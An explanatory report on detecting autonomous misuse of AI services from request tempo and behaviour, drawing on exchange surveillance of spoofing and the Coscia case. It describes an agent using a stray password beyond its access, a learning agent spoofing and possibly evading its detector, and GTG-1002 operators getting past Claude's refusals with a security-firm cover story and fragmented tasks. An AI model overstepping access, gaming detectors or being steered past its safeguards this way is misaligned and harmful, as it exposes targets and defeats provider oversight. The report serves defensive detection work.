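# Detecting autonomous misuse of AI services from request tempo and behavioural signatures

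## What providers and exchanges can see, and what counts as misuse

An AI provider is a company, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, that runs AI models on its own computers and answers requests that customers send over the internet. Many of those requests now come from agents, which are AI models that run in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and take many steps towards a goal. Most agents do ordinary work, but some help to break into computer networks or run frauds, and providers try to detect them. Providers can read the contents of requests. They can also study a sender's habits over many requests and the tempo of an account's requests, meaning their rate, spacing, regularity and daily rhythm.

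Stock and futures exchanges have an older version of this problem. Trading programs send them orders at high speed, and most are harmless, but a few exist to deceive other traders. Exchanges and their regulators have responded with detailed order records, legal definitions of bad conduct and several ways of slowing traffic. How much of this an AI provider can borrow depends a good deal on what providers and exchanges can each see.

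### An agent task in a provider's log

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a test fails. Software on the developer's machine sends the provider a request containing the instruction, some of the project's code and a list of tools the model may use. The request also carries an API key, a secret string that ties it to an account. The provider can record the key, the network address the request came from, the time, and the number of input and output tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

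The model replies with a tool call, such as an instruction to open a file. Software on the developer's machine opens the file and sends its contents back in a new request. This repeats until the model answers without calling a tool. One sentence from a person can therefore reach the provider as dozens of requests, most of them longer than the one before because each repeats the conversation so far.

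Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent, describes how to record such a task as a tree. The user's prompt is the root, and the resulting model requests and tool calls branch from it. If the agent starts a subagent to take over part of the job, the subagent's steps sit below the call that started it. The record of a tool call separates the time spent waiting for a permission decision from the time the tool ran, which gives some idea of how closely anyone is supervising. OpenObserve, a vendor of monitoring software, lists further fields: the model, tokens in and out, duration, tool name, whether the tool succeeded, and identifiers for the session and organisation. Customers export these records for their own monitoring. The records are a fair guide to the traces an agent task leaves, though Anthropic's abuse investigators may use different data.

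A provider can't always link requests to the task they belong to. Claude Code attaches an identifier that joins each request to its task only if the customer has switched on tracing and, by default, only if the software connects directly to Anthropic. Traffic that comes through a proxy service, which resells or relays access to a model, may reach the provider as separate requests with nothing linking them. An API key also doesn't prove who is sending the requests. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's review of abuse cases, describes an attacker who stole a victim's key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. During that time, the attacker's requests would have appeared under the victim's name in the provider's logs.

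### An order in an exchange's log

An order is an instruction to buy or sell a stated quantity, usually at a stated price or better. Orders that have not yet traded wait in the order book, a list of offers to buy (bids) and to sell that is largely visible to other traders.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580* (2017) requires exchanges to record what happens to each order. For example, a broker that is a member of the exchange submits a client's order to buy 500 shares at €20.00. The exchange gives the order an identification code and logs it as new. When the client lowers the price to €19.99, the exchange logs a replacement. A sale of 200 shares then partially fills the order, and the client cancels the remaining 300. Each of these events has its own row, with a time and a sequence number that shows which came first if two share a timestamp. The event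 codes also distinguish a cancellation by the trader from one by the exchange.

The same rules require the exchange to record, for every order, the member, the client, the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision, and the person or algorithm responsible for carrying it out. The exchange also marks orders that belong to a market-making strategy, in which a firm stands ready to both buy and sell and so has good reason to cancel and replace orders constantly. AI requests carry no such labels by default, so a provider has to infer which agent it is dealing with. The exchange's information is also limited, because it must record only the client for whom the member submitted the order, and not everyone further up a chain of brokers.

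US regulators go further and join the logs of different markets in a consolidated audit trail. The *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock-market regulator, describes how the trail links the reports that brokers and exchanges file about an order into one history, from its origin to its execution or cancellation. An older system that regulators still use covers only completed trades, so investigators use the audit trail for schemes that depend on cancellations. Since January 2026 the audit trail no longer has to collect customers' names, but a customer code still lets regulators follow one customer across several brokers, and they can ask the brokers for the name. The system took in 154 trillion events in 2024, and its 2026 budget is about $156 million.

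### What counts as market manipulation

Market manipulation is, broadly, conduct that gives other traders a false picture of supply, demand or price, or holds a price at an artificial level. Three kinds matter most for a comparison with AI services because they are all carried out through the orders themselves.

Spoofing is placing orders with the intent to cancel them before they trade, to mislead others about supply or demand. For example, a trader who wants to buy ten contracts cheaply places a real order for them, then offers 500 for sale slightly above the going price. Other traders see heavy supply and lower their prices, someone sells to the real order, and the trader cancels the 500. Layering is spoofing with several false orders at different prices. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2016) treats layering and spoofing as one practice, and gives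 a high ratio of cancelled orders as one possible sign of it. Quote stuffing is sending a flood of orders, changes and cancellations to confuse or slow down competitors, or to hide the trader's own strategy.

A program can run through the whole cycle in much less than a day, so what an investigator finds depends on the period over which they count orders. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2026) now confirm that authorities may use a time frame longer or shorter than a trading day, and describe this as particularly relevant to algorithmic trading. The change took effect on 5 August 2026, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's bulletin *Delegated Regulations on disclosures and trading under MAR published in OJ* (2026).

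None of these patterns proves guilt. Honest traders often cancel orders, and US law on spoofing depends on what the trader meant to do. Under guidance from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets, the trader must have intended, when placing the order, to cancel it before it traded; recklessness is not enough (CFTC, 2013). Cancelling in good faith is lawful, but a partial fill does not automatically clear a trader, and a single instance can be a violation. Industry groups had objected that the law would catch legitimate habits, such as ordering more than needed to ensure a full hedge and then cancelling the surplus. They wanted the agency to require proof of intent to manipulate as well. It refused, and said it would judge intent from the market context, the pattern of trading and the way the orders filled. Prosecutors later had to ask a jury to infer intent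 from such evidence, most famously in the case of futures trader Michael Coscia.

### What counts as autonomous misuse

Autonomous misuse has no comparable statutory list. Here, the term means harmful use of an AI service in which agents carry out most steps without a person directing each one.

The usual worry is that people will use agents to do harm. In most of the cyber operations that Anthropic described in 2026, agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. In one case, agents did nearly all of the work in stealing more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' accounts with a cloud service in about 34 hours. Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so they are poor evidence of how common such operations are.

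An agent can also do harm that nobody asked for. For example, a company might tell an agent to collect sales figures from a database. When the database refuses access, the agent finds an employee's password in a stray file and uses it. The customer is genuine, has paid with its own card and isn't hiding, so checks on identity or on links between accounts would find nothing, and the evidence is in the agent's actions. A criminal who directs agents, by contrast, has a strong incentive to look like an ordinary customer or to spread the work over an account pool (many accounts under one operator).

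A provider's evidence consists of what a request says, when and how often requests come, and how the sender behaves across requests.

The content of a request is the most direct evidence of misuse. A plain request for working ransomware, for example, needs little interpretation. Tempo can show that a program is at work, for instance when requests arrive every few seconds through the night, but an accounting firm's agent may run at the same hours as a criminal's. Behaviour across requests includes the order in which an agent uses its tools, what it does after a failure, and how much text it reads compared with how much it writes. A behavioural fingerprint is a set of measured habits that identifies a kind of agent or a particular operator.

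Harmful tasks often arrive in pieces, so checking the content of each request is not enough to detect them. Listing the services that run on a server, checking whether a password works and sorting the contents of a database are all routine administration, but carried out in sequence against somebody else's network, they are the stages of a break-in. An operator can write software that holds the overall plan and gives the model one stage at a time, and a filter that reads each request separately will then flag little. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a case in which each part "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation".

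Market surveillance has a similar difficulty. A single order to sell 500 contracts is lawful, and so is a single cancellation, so only the sequence gives an investigator grounds for suspicion. This similarity is the best reason to think that exchanges' methods might also work for AI services.

### The order is the act, the request is not

The analogy is weaker regarding where the harm happens. A spoofer deceives other traders through orders. The exchange's log contains every order the spoofer sends it, the other traders' reactions, the price movement and the trade from which the spoofer profits, but not the spoofer's intent.

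An AI provider usually sees only the requests behind an act that takes place elsewhere. When an agent breaks into a company's network, the provider has the commands the model wrote and whatever the operator's software reported back, which may be incomplete or untrue. It often can't tell whether a command ran. It also can't easily tell whether the target's owner had agreed to a security test, because hired testers and attackers send many of the same requests, and the provider has probably never seen the document that grants permission. Anthropic acknowledges that it can observe only the use of its own model, so an operator who divides a job among several providers shows each of them only part of it.

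Exchanges do not always see everything either. The European Commission lists manipulation in which someone trades on one venue to move the price on another, and schemes that rely on false news, which does not appear in any order book. Regulators can address part of this problem with the shared audit trail. AI providers share intelligence about particular cases, but no one keeps a common record of requests across providers.

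An AI provider has more direct evidence of a user's purpose than an exchange has of a trader's. An order contains a price and a quantity but not the reason for the trade. Requests to an AI model contain instructions, file names, error messages and sometimes an explicit statement of purpose. Careful operators lie in this text, but a provider that notices an odd tempo can still go back and read it. An exchange would need to obtain the trader's messages to get comparable evidence.

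### How to describe a detector's accuracy

A detector's recall is the share of misuse cases that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged cases that are misuse. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags, and the base rate is the share of all cases that are misuse. A "case" may be a request, a session or an account, and the choice changes the numbers. A detector that misses most of the requests in an attack may still catch the account, because one correctly flagged request is enough.

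Precision is the share of flagged cases that are misuse, while the false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that are flagged. An AI provider handles a vast amount of ordinary traffic, so when misuse is rare, false alarms can outnumber correct detections even at a very low false-positive rate.

Recall is the hardest of these to measure, because it requires knowing about the misuse the detector missed. An exchange can at least run a new detector over old orders and look for the full pattern of false order, trade and cancellation, though it still has to argue about intent. A provider may never learn that a quiet account was part of a break-in unless the victim, the police or another company tells it.

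## How exchanges and regulators detect manipulative trading

A spoofing case usually starts with an automated alert. Analysts then reconstruct what the trader did, compare it with what other traders do, and look for an innocent explanation. If the case reaches court, the two sides argue about what the trader intended when placing an order. Software does much of the early work, and an AI provider could copy a good part of it, but the later stages depend on human judgement and on evidence from outside the order log.

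### From the log to an alert

Investigators first need to establish the order of events, which may be only fractions of a second apart. According to the Seventh Circuit's appeal ruling in *United States v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the futures trader's software took about two-thirds of a second to sell a few contracts at an inflated price, buy them back at a deflated one, and cancel the large orders that had moved the price. If two exchanges' clocks differed by a second, their combined logs could place a cancellation before the trade it followed, and hide the pattern. Sequence numbers show the order of events within one exchange, but not between two. EU and US rules therefore require exchanges and their members to keep their clocks close to a common reference time.

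Investigators also need to know which orders came from the same trader, because spoofing is visible only in the sequence of one trader's orders. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, points out that public market data are anonymous, so nobody can use them to trace two orders to one sender. Brogaard, Li and Yang (2023), in *Does High Frequency Market Manipulation Harm Market Quality?*, instead used proprietary order records that identify each user. Regulators can routinely obtain such records through the client and algorithm fields in the EU's order records and the customer codes in the US audit trail.

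The algorithm field matters because one firm may run many programs. If a firm runs a large market-making program and a small one that spoofs, the market-making orders could easily hide the spoofing in the firm's totals. An analyst who splits the totals by algorithm would see two quite different records. But firms supply these identifiers themselves, so a dishonest firm could run both programs under one label.

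Once the log has times and trader identities, a detector can replay it, rebuilding the order book after every event. It looks for a sequence such as a large order near the best price, a small order from the same trader on the other side, a trade on the small order, and then a quick cancellation of the large one. Analysts have to choose what counts as "large", "near" and "quick". Loose settings flag too many honest traders, while strict ones let a spoofer avoid detection by slightly changing the pattern.

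Spoofing programs are easier to detect because they repeat the same cycle so often. Coscia's software repeated its cycle tens of thousands of times in about ten weeks, so a detector that missed 99% of the rounds would still have raised hundreds of alerts about one person. WatersTechnology's *Market Cops Dust for Fingerprints in Modern Spoofing Cases* describes a similar case in mid-2011 at the European venue of the Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), where the surveillance analyst Alan Jukes had built a tool that raised hundreds of alerts a day about a single trader in crude oil futures. That many alerts about one trader justified a closer look, even if no single alert was convincing.

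What happens next depends partly on who noticed. In the EU, exchanges and brokers must send their national regulator a suspicious transaction and order report when they reasonably suspect manipulation. The duty extends to orders that the trader changed or cancelled, which is essential for spoofing, since the suspicious orders are the ones that never traded. A broker knows its client and can read their correspondence, but it doesn't see what the client does through other brokers. The regulator can put reports from several firms together. (Schemes that spread over several accounts or venues need further methods of linking.)

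Most investigations never reach a criminal court. According to the National Law Review, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority secured 288 enforcement outcomes in 2018/2019, of which only 12 were criminal. At the time of that article, UK regulators had not criminally prosecuted anyone for spoofing. *Order and Trade Data Analysis in Recent Spoofing Investigations* (Haas and Pegden, 2024) examines the authority's more recent spoofing cases. A regulator seeking a fine or trading ban has an easier task than a prosecutor, who must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. An AI provider closing an account has an easier task still, since it needs only a breach of its terms of service.

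### Rules that count messages

Several jurisdictions also sort traders by how many messages they send (orders, changes to orders and cancellations). They do this before anyone suspects wrongdoing, to decide who must keep better records and submit to closer supervision.

Under EU law, trading is high-frequency if a firm uses infrastructure designed to minimise delay, leaves decisions about individual orders to a program, and sends messages at a high rate. In a 2017 regulation, the European Commission set the threshold at an average of two messages a second in any one instrument or four a second across all instruments on a venue. Over a trading day of eight and a half hours, two messages a second comes to about 61,000, far more than a person could send by hand. A firm that meets the definition needs authorisation even if it trades only with its own money. It must also keep accurate, time-sequenced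 records of all its orders, including cancelled ones.

China's stock exchanges count orders and cancellations for each account. Under rules that took effect in July 2025, an account is high-frequency if the total reaches 300 in one second or 20,000 in one day. The first limit applies to short bursts, while the second would catch a program that sent only about 1.4 orders or cancellations a second throughout the four-hour trading day. Accounts that reach either limit have to give the exchange more information about their systems, and the exchange monitors them more closely and may charge them more.

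In India, retail investors who use a program to send more than ten orders a second must register the algorithm with the exchange. The exchanges set this threshold under a framework that the market regulator introduced in 2025. Investors below the threshold do not have to register, but their orders still carry a general tag that marks them as algorithmic.

Crossing one of these lines is not evidence of manipulation, and could hardly be, given how much of the market is automated. Vega Economics' *Spoofing Enforcement in an Increasingly Complex World*, from a consultancy, puts automated orders at about 70.2% of US futures volume in the two years to October 2018. A manipulator can also stay below a published limit by slowing down or by using more accounts. The thresholds are more useful as a way to make fast traders identifiable in advance, so that an investigator who later has a question about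 an algorithm already knows whose it is and has its records. AI providers could do something similar by asking customers above a certain request rate to describe the agents they run, without treating those customers as suspects. (Some exchanges also charge traders who send many orders for each trade, which is a limit on traffic more than a means of detection.)

### Measures of an order stream

Investigators need measures that separate a spoofer from the many honest traders who also send and cancel orders quickly. The most common ones are simple to calculate:

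- Order-to-trade ratio = orders sent ÷ orders executed
- Cancellation ratio = orders cancelled ÷ orders sent
- Order lifetime = time of cancellation or execution − time of entry
- Fill-rate difference = share of small orders executed − share of large orders executed

A second version of the order-to-trade ratio divides the average size of a trader's orders by the average size of the orders that traded. The two versions can lead to opposite conclusions.

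Suppose a market maker sends 100 orders for ten contracts each. Two trade in full, and the market maker cancels the other 98. A spoofer also sends 100 orders: 25 real orders for five contracts each and 75 false orders for fifty each. Thirteen of the real orders trade, and the spoofer cancels the rest.

| Measure | Market maker | Spoofer |
|---|---|---|
| Order-to-trade ratio, by number | 50 | 7.7 |
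| Cancellation ratio | 98% | 87% |
| Order-to-trade ratio, by size | 100% | 775% |
| Fill-rate difference | none (one order size) | 52 percentage points |

The market maker looks far worse than the spoofer on the first two measures. The last two pick out the spoofer because they depend on how differently a trader treats large and small orders. A market maker who cancels constantly but uses one order size will always score close to 100% on the size-based ratio, however few of the orders trade.

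An order's lifetime is harder to use alone, since market makers also withdraw orders within a fraction of a second when prices move. It becomes informative when an investigator compares similarly sized orders from similarly fast traders. The fill-rate difference also has a weakness, because someone must choose the cutoff between small and large orders. That was easy in Coscia's case because his software used two very different sizes, but the cutoff would be easier to dispute if a trader used many sizes.

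### How prosecutors proved Coscia's intent

Coscia commissioned two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, and used them for about ten weeks from August 2011. In one round of copper trading, he offered to sell five contracts at 32755, slightly above the market. The software then placed large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750, and the apparent demand drew in a buyer at his price. To buy the contracts back more cheaply, the software bid for five at 32750 and placed orders to sell 184, first at 32770 and then at 32765. The price fell, his small bid was filled, and the software cancelled the large orders.

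Coscia's scheme used more than 450,000 large orders and earned him $1.4 million, or about three dollars per large order. These orders sometimes put up to $50 million at risk, so the software had to withdraw them before anyone could trade against them.

At his appeal, Coscia argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders and that nothing tangible separated his intent from theirs. John Redman, ICE's director of compliance, testified that Coscia placed 24,814 large orders on the exchange, of which 0.5% traded, and 6,782 small orders, of which about 52% traded. Across both sizes, roughly 88% of his orders on ICE failed to trade. That is below the 98% his lawyers cited for high-frequency traders, so cancellations alone did not show that his intent was different.

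Separating Coscia's orders by size shows a large difference in how often they filled. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), 35.61% of his small orders filled and 0.08% of his large ones, so a small order was about 445 times as likely to trade. On ICE, the factor was about 100. Some gap would be natural, because a large order is harder to fill completely and may sit further from the current price. But Coscia used two order sizes with very different cancellation rates, while Redman testified that traders normally use orders of roughly one size and so have a single cancellation rate.

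Prosecutors then compared Coscia with other high-frequency traders. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed on the market for more than a second, against 65% of theirs. This comparison is particularly strong because it holds speed and order size roughly constant, so the gap can't be explained by fast traders cancelling fast. An economic consultant calculated his size-based order-to-trade ratio as 1,592%, meaning that his average order was about sixteen times as large as his average trade. Other market participants' ratios ranged from 91% to 264%. Coscia also accounted for 96% of all cancellations in Brent crude futures on ICE over the two months, although that figure alone shows only that he cancelled a great deal.

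These comparisons made an innocent explanation hard to believe, but they showed only what Coscia did. The best evidence of his intent came from Jeremiah Park, the programmer who designed the software. Park testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and would "pump" the market. He also said the software cancelled a large order after a set time (usually measured in milliseconds), when part of a large order filled, or when the small order had filled completely.

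Those conditions matter because honest traders also give cancellation instructions in advance. For example, a fill-or-kill order cancels itself unless it can trade in full at once. The Seventh Circuit distinguished such orders from Coscia's because their users want them to trade if certain conditions hold, while he designed his large orders to avoid trading. A cautious market maker might also cancel the rest of an order after a partial fill, so that feature of Coscia's design isn't conclusive by itself, but the jury found it sufficient together with the instruction to build a decoy.

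Coscia said his orders were real and anyone could have traded against them. He told the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) that he had watched the screen for years and noticed more trading when one side of the market was larger than the other. Asked why only the large orders had protection against being filled, he said that was just how the software worked. The jury convicted him, and the trial judge sentenced him to three years in prison. The appeals court upheld the conviction and the sentence, saying that in a circumstantial case "no single piece of evidence necessarily establishes spoofing", but that the evidence as a whole was sufficient.

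Peer comparison can also help a defendant. Vega Economics (2021) describes the trial of a trader named Flotron, in which a witness testified that another trader, Chan, cancelled large orders at twice Flotron's rate. The witness also said Flotron had filled more orders than someone intending to spoof would have. The jury acquitted Flotron. Prosecutors have still continued to use the criminal law against spoofing. Bloomberg Law's *Spoofing Market Manipulation Cases Set Stage for More Enforcement* treats Coscia's appeal as the first of three Seventh Circuit rulings that set the limits for such cases and showed enforcers how to bring more.

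The difficulty in applying this method to AI services is choosing the peers. Prosecutors could compare Coscia with other high-frequency traders because everyone agreed on who those traders were. If an AI provider compares an overnight coding agent with people who chat for ten minutes a day, the agent will look extreme on almost every measure. The provider has to identify the kind of agent before it can judge whether the behaviour is unusual for that kind. Evidence of intent may be easier to get, since a provider can often read the operator's instructions, while the court needed a witness to Coscia's request for a decoy.

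### How well automated detectors perform

Researchers have tried to replace hand-written rules with models that learn from examples, but their main difficulty is finding enough of them. Few cases end in a public decision, and fewer come with order records that show who sent each order. Prosecuted cases are also a biased sample, because they involve only traders who were noticed and whose intent seemed provable. A model trained on them may be good mainly at finding crude, repetitive spoofing.

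Several studies have worked with real cases. Anne Zhao's *Machine learning approaches for market manipulation detection in surveillance systems* focuses on layering, using historical order data and manipulation cases that the French financial regulator had documented. It reports that models built for specific cases outperformed the existing rule-based algorithms. The models were not ready to run a whole surveillance system, which would need better ways of combining rules, evaluating results and fitting the models into existing software. Byrd also cites work by Li, Wu and Liu, who used data that Chinese regulators had released after enforcement actions to identify the days on which spoofing had taken place. Identifying a day is much less precise than identifying an order, but it gives investigators a place to start.

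The kind of data available limits what any method can detect. Byrd reports that Leangarun and colleagues trained a neural network on completed trades alone. It learned to detect a "pump and dump", in which manipulators drive up a price and then sell, but not spoofing, as expected, since the data didn't include cancelled orders. Mendonça and De Genaro had better data from a Brazilian brokerage, with an anonymous but consistent identifier for each trader, and identified likely spoofing with a decision tree that experts had designed.

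Other researchers work around the shortage by inserting artificial spoofing into real data. In *Detecting Multilevel Manipulation from Limit Order Book via Cascaded Contrastive Representation Learning*, Lin and Yang (2025) injected false orders at several price levels into one day of Nasdaq order books for Cisco, Tesla and Intel. No manipulation had been reported for that day. They first trained a network to compress and reconstruct the order book, to learn what the book normally looks like. A second network combined the result with hand-made features and learned to place spoofing episodes close together and away from normal trading. A standard anomaly detector then scored each episode.

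Lin and Yang's best model had a recall of 95.2% and a precision of 40.2%. It caught nearly all of the injected spoofing, but about six in ten of its alerts were false. The learned representation helped, since the same anomaly detector without it had a recall of 73.9% and a precision of 16%. Lin and Yang also weighted their evaluation heavily towards recall because they considered missing a manipulator worse than raising a false alarm. That is reasonable for an exchange whose analysts check alerts, but it would be a poor choice for a system that blocked accounts automatically.

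The 40.2% also depends on the base rate. With recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *b*,

precision = (*r* × *b*) ÷ (*r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

If spoofing were a hundred times rarer in a real market than in Lin and Yang's test data, and nothing else changed, fewer than one alert in a hundred would be correct.

When manipulation is rare, even a nearly perfect detector can raise mostly false alarms. Byrd built a simulated stock market containing a scripted spoofer. Other traders in a simulation can react to the false orders, which they can't do when a researcher adds orders to old data. Byrd divided each trader's activity into runs of twenty actions, producing about 2.6 million runs, 3.2% of them from the spoofer. The detector's only inputs were whether each action placed or cancelled an order and whether the order was to buy or sell. On runs not used in training, it missed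 one spoofing run and wrongly flagged 36 of roughly half a million innocent ones, so 99.8% of its alarms were correct. But if only one run in a million were spoofing, the same error rates would mean that about 1.4% of alarms were correct.

The error rates may also be higher in real markets. Byrd's honest traders followed simple strategies and none was a market maker, so a trader who repeatedly placed and cancelled orders stood out. Real markets contain many firms that place and cancel orders all day, and some manipulators deliberately imitate them. Order size was very important in the case against Coscia, but a version of the detector given only order quantities found about 8% of the spoofing runs. That result probably has more to do with the simulated traders than with spoofing itself.

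Exchanges can reduce the base-rate problem by counting alerts per trader, as Jukes did. A spoofing program triggers the detector repeatedly, while random false alarms are spread thinly across many traders. Counting works less well if the errors aren't random. A market maker whose normal trading resembles spoofing could also trigger hundreds of false alerts a day, and someone would then have to compare it with other market makers. AI providers will have the same difficulty with customers whose honest work looks like an attack, such as security testers.

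### When a program learns to spoof by itself

The case against Coscia relied on the instructions he had given a programmer. In Byrd's main experiment, nobody gives the program such instructions.

Byrd replaced the scripted spoofer with a reinforcement-learning agent, a program that tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for them and gradually learns to favour those that earn higher rewards. Its reward was the profit from each completed trade, minus a small penalty for every message. It could buy immediately, bid slightly below the current price, refresh or cancel its bids, sell what it held, or do nothing. Each of these actions is lawful, and the reward did not refer to spoofing.

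A restricted version of the agent, which could only buy, sell or wait, earned an average of $405 per simulated day. It couldn't spoof, and the detector scored it at almost zero on a scale from 0 to 1. Once the agent could also place and cancel bids, its average profit rose to between about $24,000 and $121,000, depending on the size of its bids, and its average detector score rose to 0.755. The agent had learned to buy shares, place bids to create the appearance of demand, and sell when other traders pushed up the price. Most of its profit came from high-frequency traders that tried to predict prices from the order book. It also suffered rare but catastrophic losses, which Byrd suspects occurred when another trader traded against its bids.

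An exchange that compared this agent with its peers would have had good grounds for an alert, but a prosecutor would have had much less evidence. The developer could truthfully testify that the only instruction was to make money, and no witness like Park could describe a decoy. Since the CFTC does not count reckless trading as spoofing, Byrd suggests that inadvertent spoofing by a learning agent may not currently be a violation.

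This defence would probably weaken with time. A developer who has seen the alerts, understands what the program does and keeps running it can no longer say that the result was an accident. Investigators would then look for evidence of what the developer knew in test results, messages and warnings from the exchange, whereas in Coscia's case they looked at the program's design. A developer who never checks would be harder to convict than an attentive one, which is an uncomfortable result. EU law largely avoids this problem in administrative cases, because its definition of manipulation covers orders likely to give a misleading signal, whatever the trader intended, unless the trader can show a legitimate reason and an accepted market practice.

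Byrd's proposed remedy is to use the detector during training. In one version, the agent's reward for a profitable trade shrinks as the detector's score rises:

adjusted reward = reward × (1 − detector score)

A trade then earns nothing if the detector scores it as certain spoofing. In a second version, the agent runs each possible action through the detector before choosing, and becomes less likely to take those that would make its recent history look like spoofing. The two versions lowered the average score to 0.072 and 0.043. Profits stayed at about $20,000 and $22,000 a day, roughly forty times what the honest agents earned.

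Byrd concludes that these agents were profitable without spoofing, but the agent that checked its actions may have found a form of spoofing that the detector did not recognise. The order-book traders lost about $84,000 a day on average to this agent, compared with less than $2,000 when a scripted honest trader took its place. The agent may instead have found a legitimate strategy that happened to hurt the same traders that spoofing would. Byrd acknowledges that the method can inhibit only behaviour that the detector recognises, and defines spoofing in the experiment as a high detector score. An agent that learned to evade the detector would therefore be counted as having stopped spoofing.

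The same risk would arise if an AI developer trained agents to avoid setting off a provider's misuse detector. Intent is less of an obstacle for providers than for prosecutors. When an agent breaks into a database that its user only wanted it to read, the provider can stop it without showing that anyone meant harm. The provider still has a practical reason to find out who intended what, because a customer whose agent went wrong needs a warning and perhaps tighter permissions, while a criminal who ordered the break-in will probably open another account.

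## What the timing and volume of requests reveal

A provider can calculate several simple measures of the tempo and volume of each customer's requests from the timestamps and token counts in its logs, without reading the requests.

### Measures of tempo

The request rate is the number of requests an account sends in a given period. The inter-request interval is the time between consecutive requests from the same source. Suppose one account sends requests at intervals of 58, 60, 62 and 60 seconds, and another at intervals of 5, 120, 15 and 100 seconds. Both average one request a minute, but the first looks like it runs on a timer, while the second could be a person typing questions and reading the answers.

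The coefficient of variation measures this difference:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the intervals ÷ mean interval

The first account's intervals have a standard deviation of about 1.4 seconds and a coefficient of variation near 0.02, compared with about 51 seconds and about 0.84 for the second account. Requests that arrive independently and at random have a coefficient of about 1. The coefficient doesn't depend on speed, so an agent that runs every four hours and a script that sends a request every four seconds can both score close to zero.

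Low coefficients don't always come from machines, or high ones from people. Programs often work in bursts, sending groups of requests much closer together than their usual spacing. A program that sends 60 requests one second apart at the start of every hour averages one request a minute, but its coefficient is about 7.6. Coding agents do something similar when they finish a task and sit idle until their user returns.

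Concurrency, the number of requests in progress at the same time, roughly equals the request rate multiplied by the average reply time. If replies take ten seconds, an agent that waits for each one can send at most six requests a minute. An account that averages two requests a second would have about 20 in progress at any moment, so it must be running many conversations at once.

The input-output ratio is the number of tokens an account sends divided by the number it gets back. Someone who asks a 50-token question and receives a 500-token answer has a ratio of 0.1, while an agent that reads a 100,000-token file and writes a 1,000-token summary has a ratio of 100. Each request an agent sends repeats the earlier ones, so long tasks have high ratios whatever the agent is doing, unless the provider counts only the new text. In a ten-step task that adds 2,000 tokens at each step, for example,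 the provider receives 110,000 input tokens, of which only 20,000 are new.

### The GTG-1002 case

These measures are best known from Anthropic's investigation of GTG-1002, its name for a group it believes with high confidence is sponsored by the Chinese state. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic found that the group was using Claude Code to attack roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a handful of them. Its human operators chose the targets, and their software split each attack into harmless-looking tasks for several instances of Claude. To get past the model's refusals, the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and described the attacks as defensive testing.

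Anthropic estimated from the operation's tempo, request volume and pattern of activity that the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work. At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, often several per second. The original announcement and some reports gave the rate as thousands per second, but Anthropic corrected this the next day. The correction matters a good deal for detection because thousands of requests per second from one customer would be extraordinary, whereas a company running a few dozen coding agents in parallel could easily send several per second.

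Anthropic treats the request rate as proof that the AI was working autonomously. The rate does rule out a person writing each request, but somebody could still have been supervising the agents closely, giving them new instructions every few minutes.

The time between human decisions is better evidence. In one example from the investigation, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a weakness, writing code to exploit it and exploring the network behind it. A person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the exploitation. In another example, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on the results. A person made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign.

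In these two examples, people account for between 1% and 14% of the working time. Anthropic puts their share of the total effort at 10 to 20%, so its estimate presumably includes other work, such as choosing targets. Anthropic doesn't explain the calculation, and its figure of 80 to 90% for the AI's share is probably the investigators' judgement, informed by the tempo of requests, rather than a measurement.

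Anthropic also noticed that Claude was taking in far more data than it wrote. It inferred that the model was analysing stolen information, since a model explaining things to a human reader would have produced more text. This is plausible, given that the operators had Claude sort stolen records by intelligence value. But a coding agent that reads a large codebase to change one line would have a similar ratio of input to output. Investigators could also read the requests, which made the inference much safer.

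According to Anthropic, "the sustained nature of the attack" finally triggered detection, after the cover story had worked for long enough to get the campaign started. Anthropic does not say whether "sustained" refers to the volume of requests, to suspicious content that built up over time, or to both. In each case, the attack was detected from evidence that accumulated over many requests, after checks on single requests had failed.

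Over the next ten days, investigators banned accounts as they identified them and warned the affected organisations. Much of the published timing analysis concerns how the operation worked, so it is more useful for reconstructing an attack than for detecting one in the first place. Anthropic has since improved its cyberattack classifiers and begun prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks early.

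### Tempo as the target sees it

The target of an attack may see a very different tempo than the AI provider does. *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (Markovic, 2026) describes an attack on Perplexity, an AI company, in which an agent spent two weeks looking for credentials that would give its operator access to other companies' AI models.

The attacker created a few disposable accounts in late October 2026 and began with quiet reconnaissance. On 2 November, the agent switched to rapid sweeps and sent about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, an average of roughly 62 a second. The reported rate of more than 200 a second must therefore have been a brief peak. Two 15-minute bursts followed the next day, averaging about 10 and 14 requests a second.

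The company that supplied the agent's model may not have seen similar traffic. An agent can write a script in a single reply, and the script can then send thousands of requests to the target without calling the model again. Files the attacker left exposed on a server give some idea of how fast the agents themselves worked. In one campaign, a single worker agent created 276 follow-up tasks over 19.5 hours, or about one every four minutes, and ran up to 14 of them in parallel. Each task may have needed many requests to the model, but a busy coding agent could plausibly work at the same pace.

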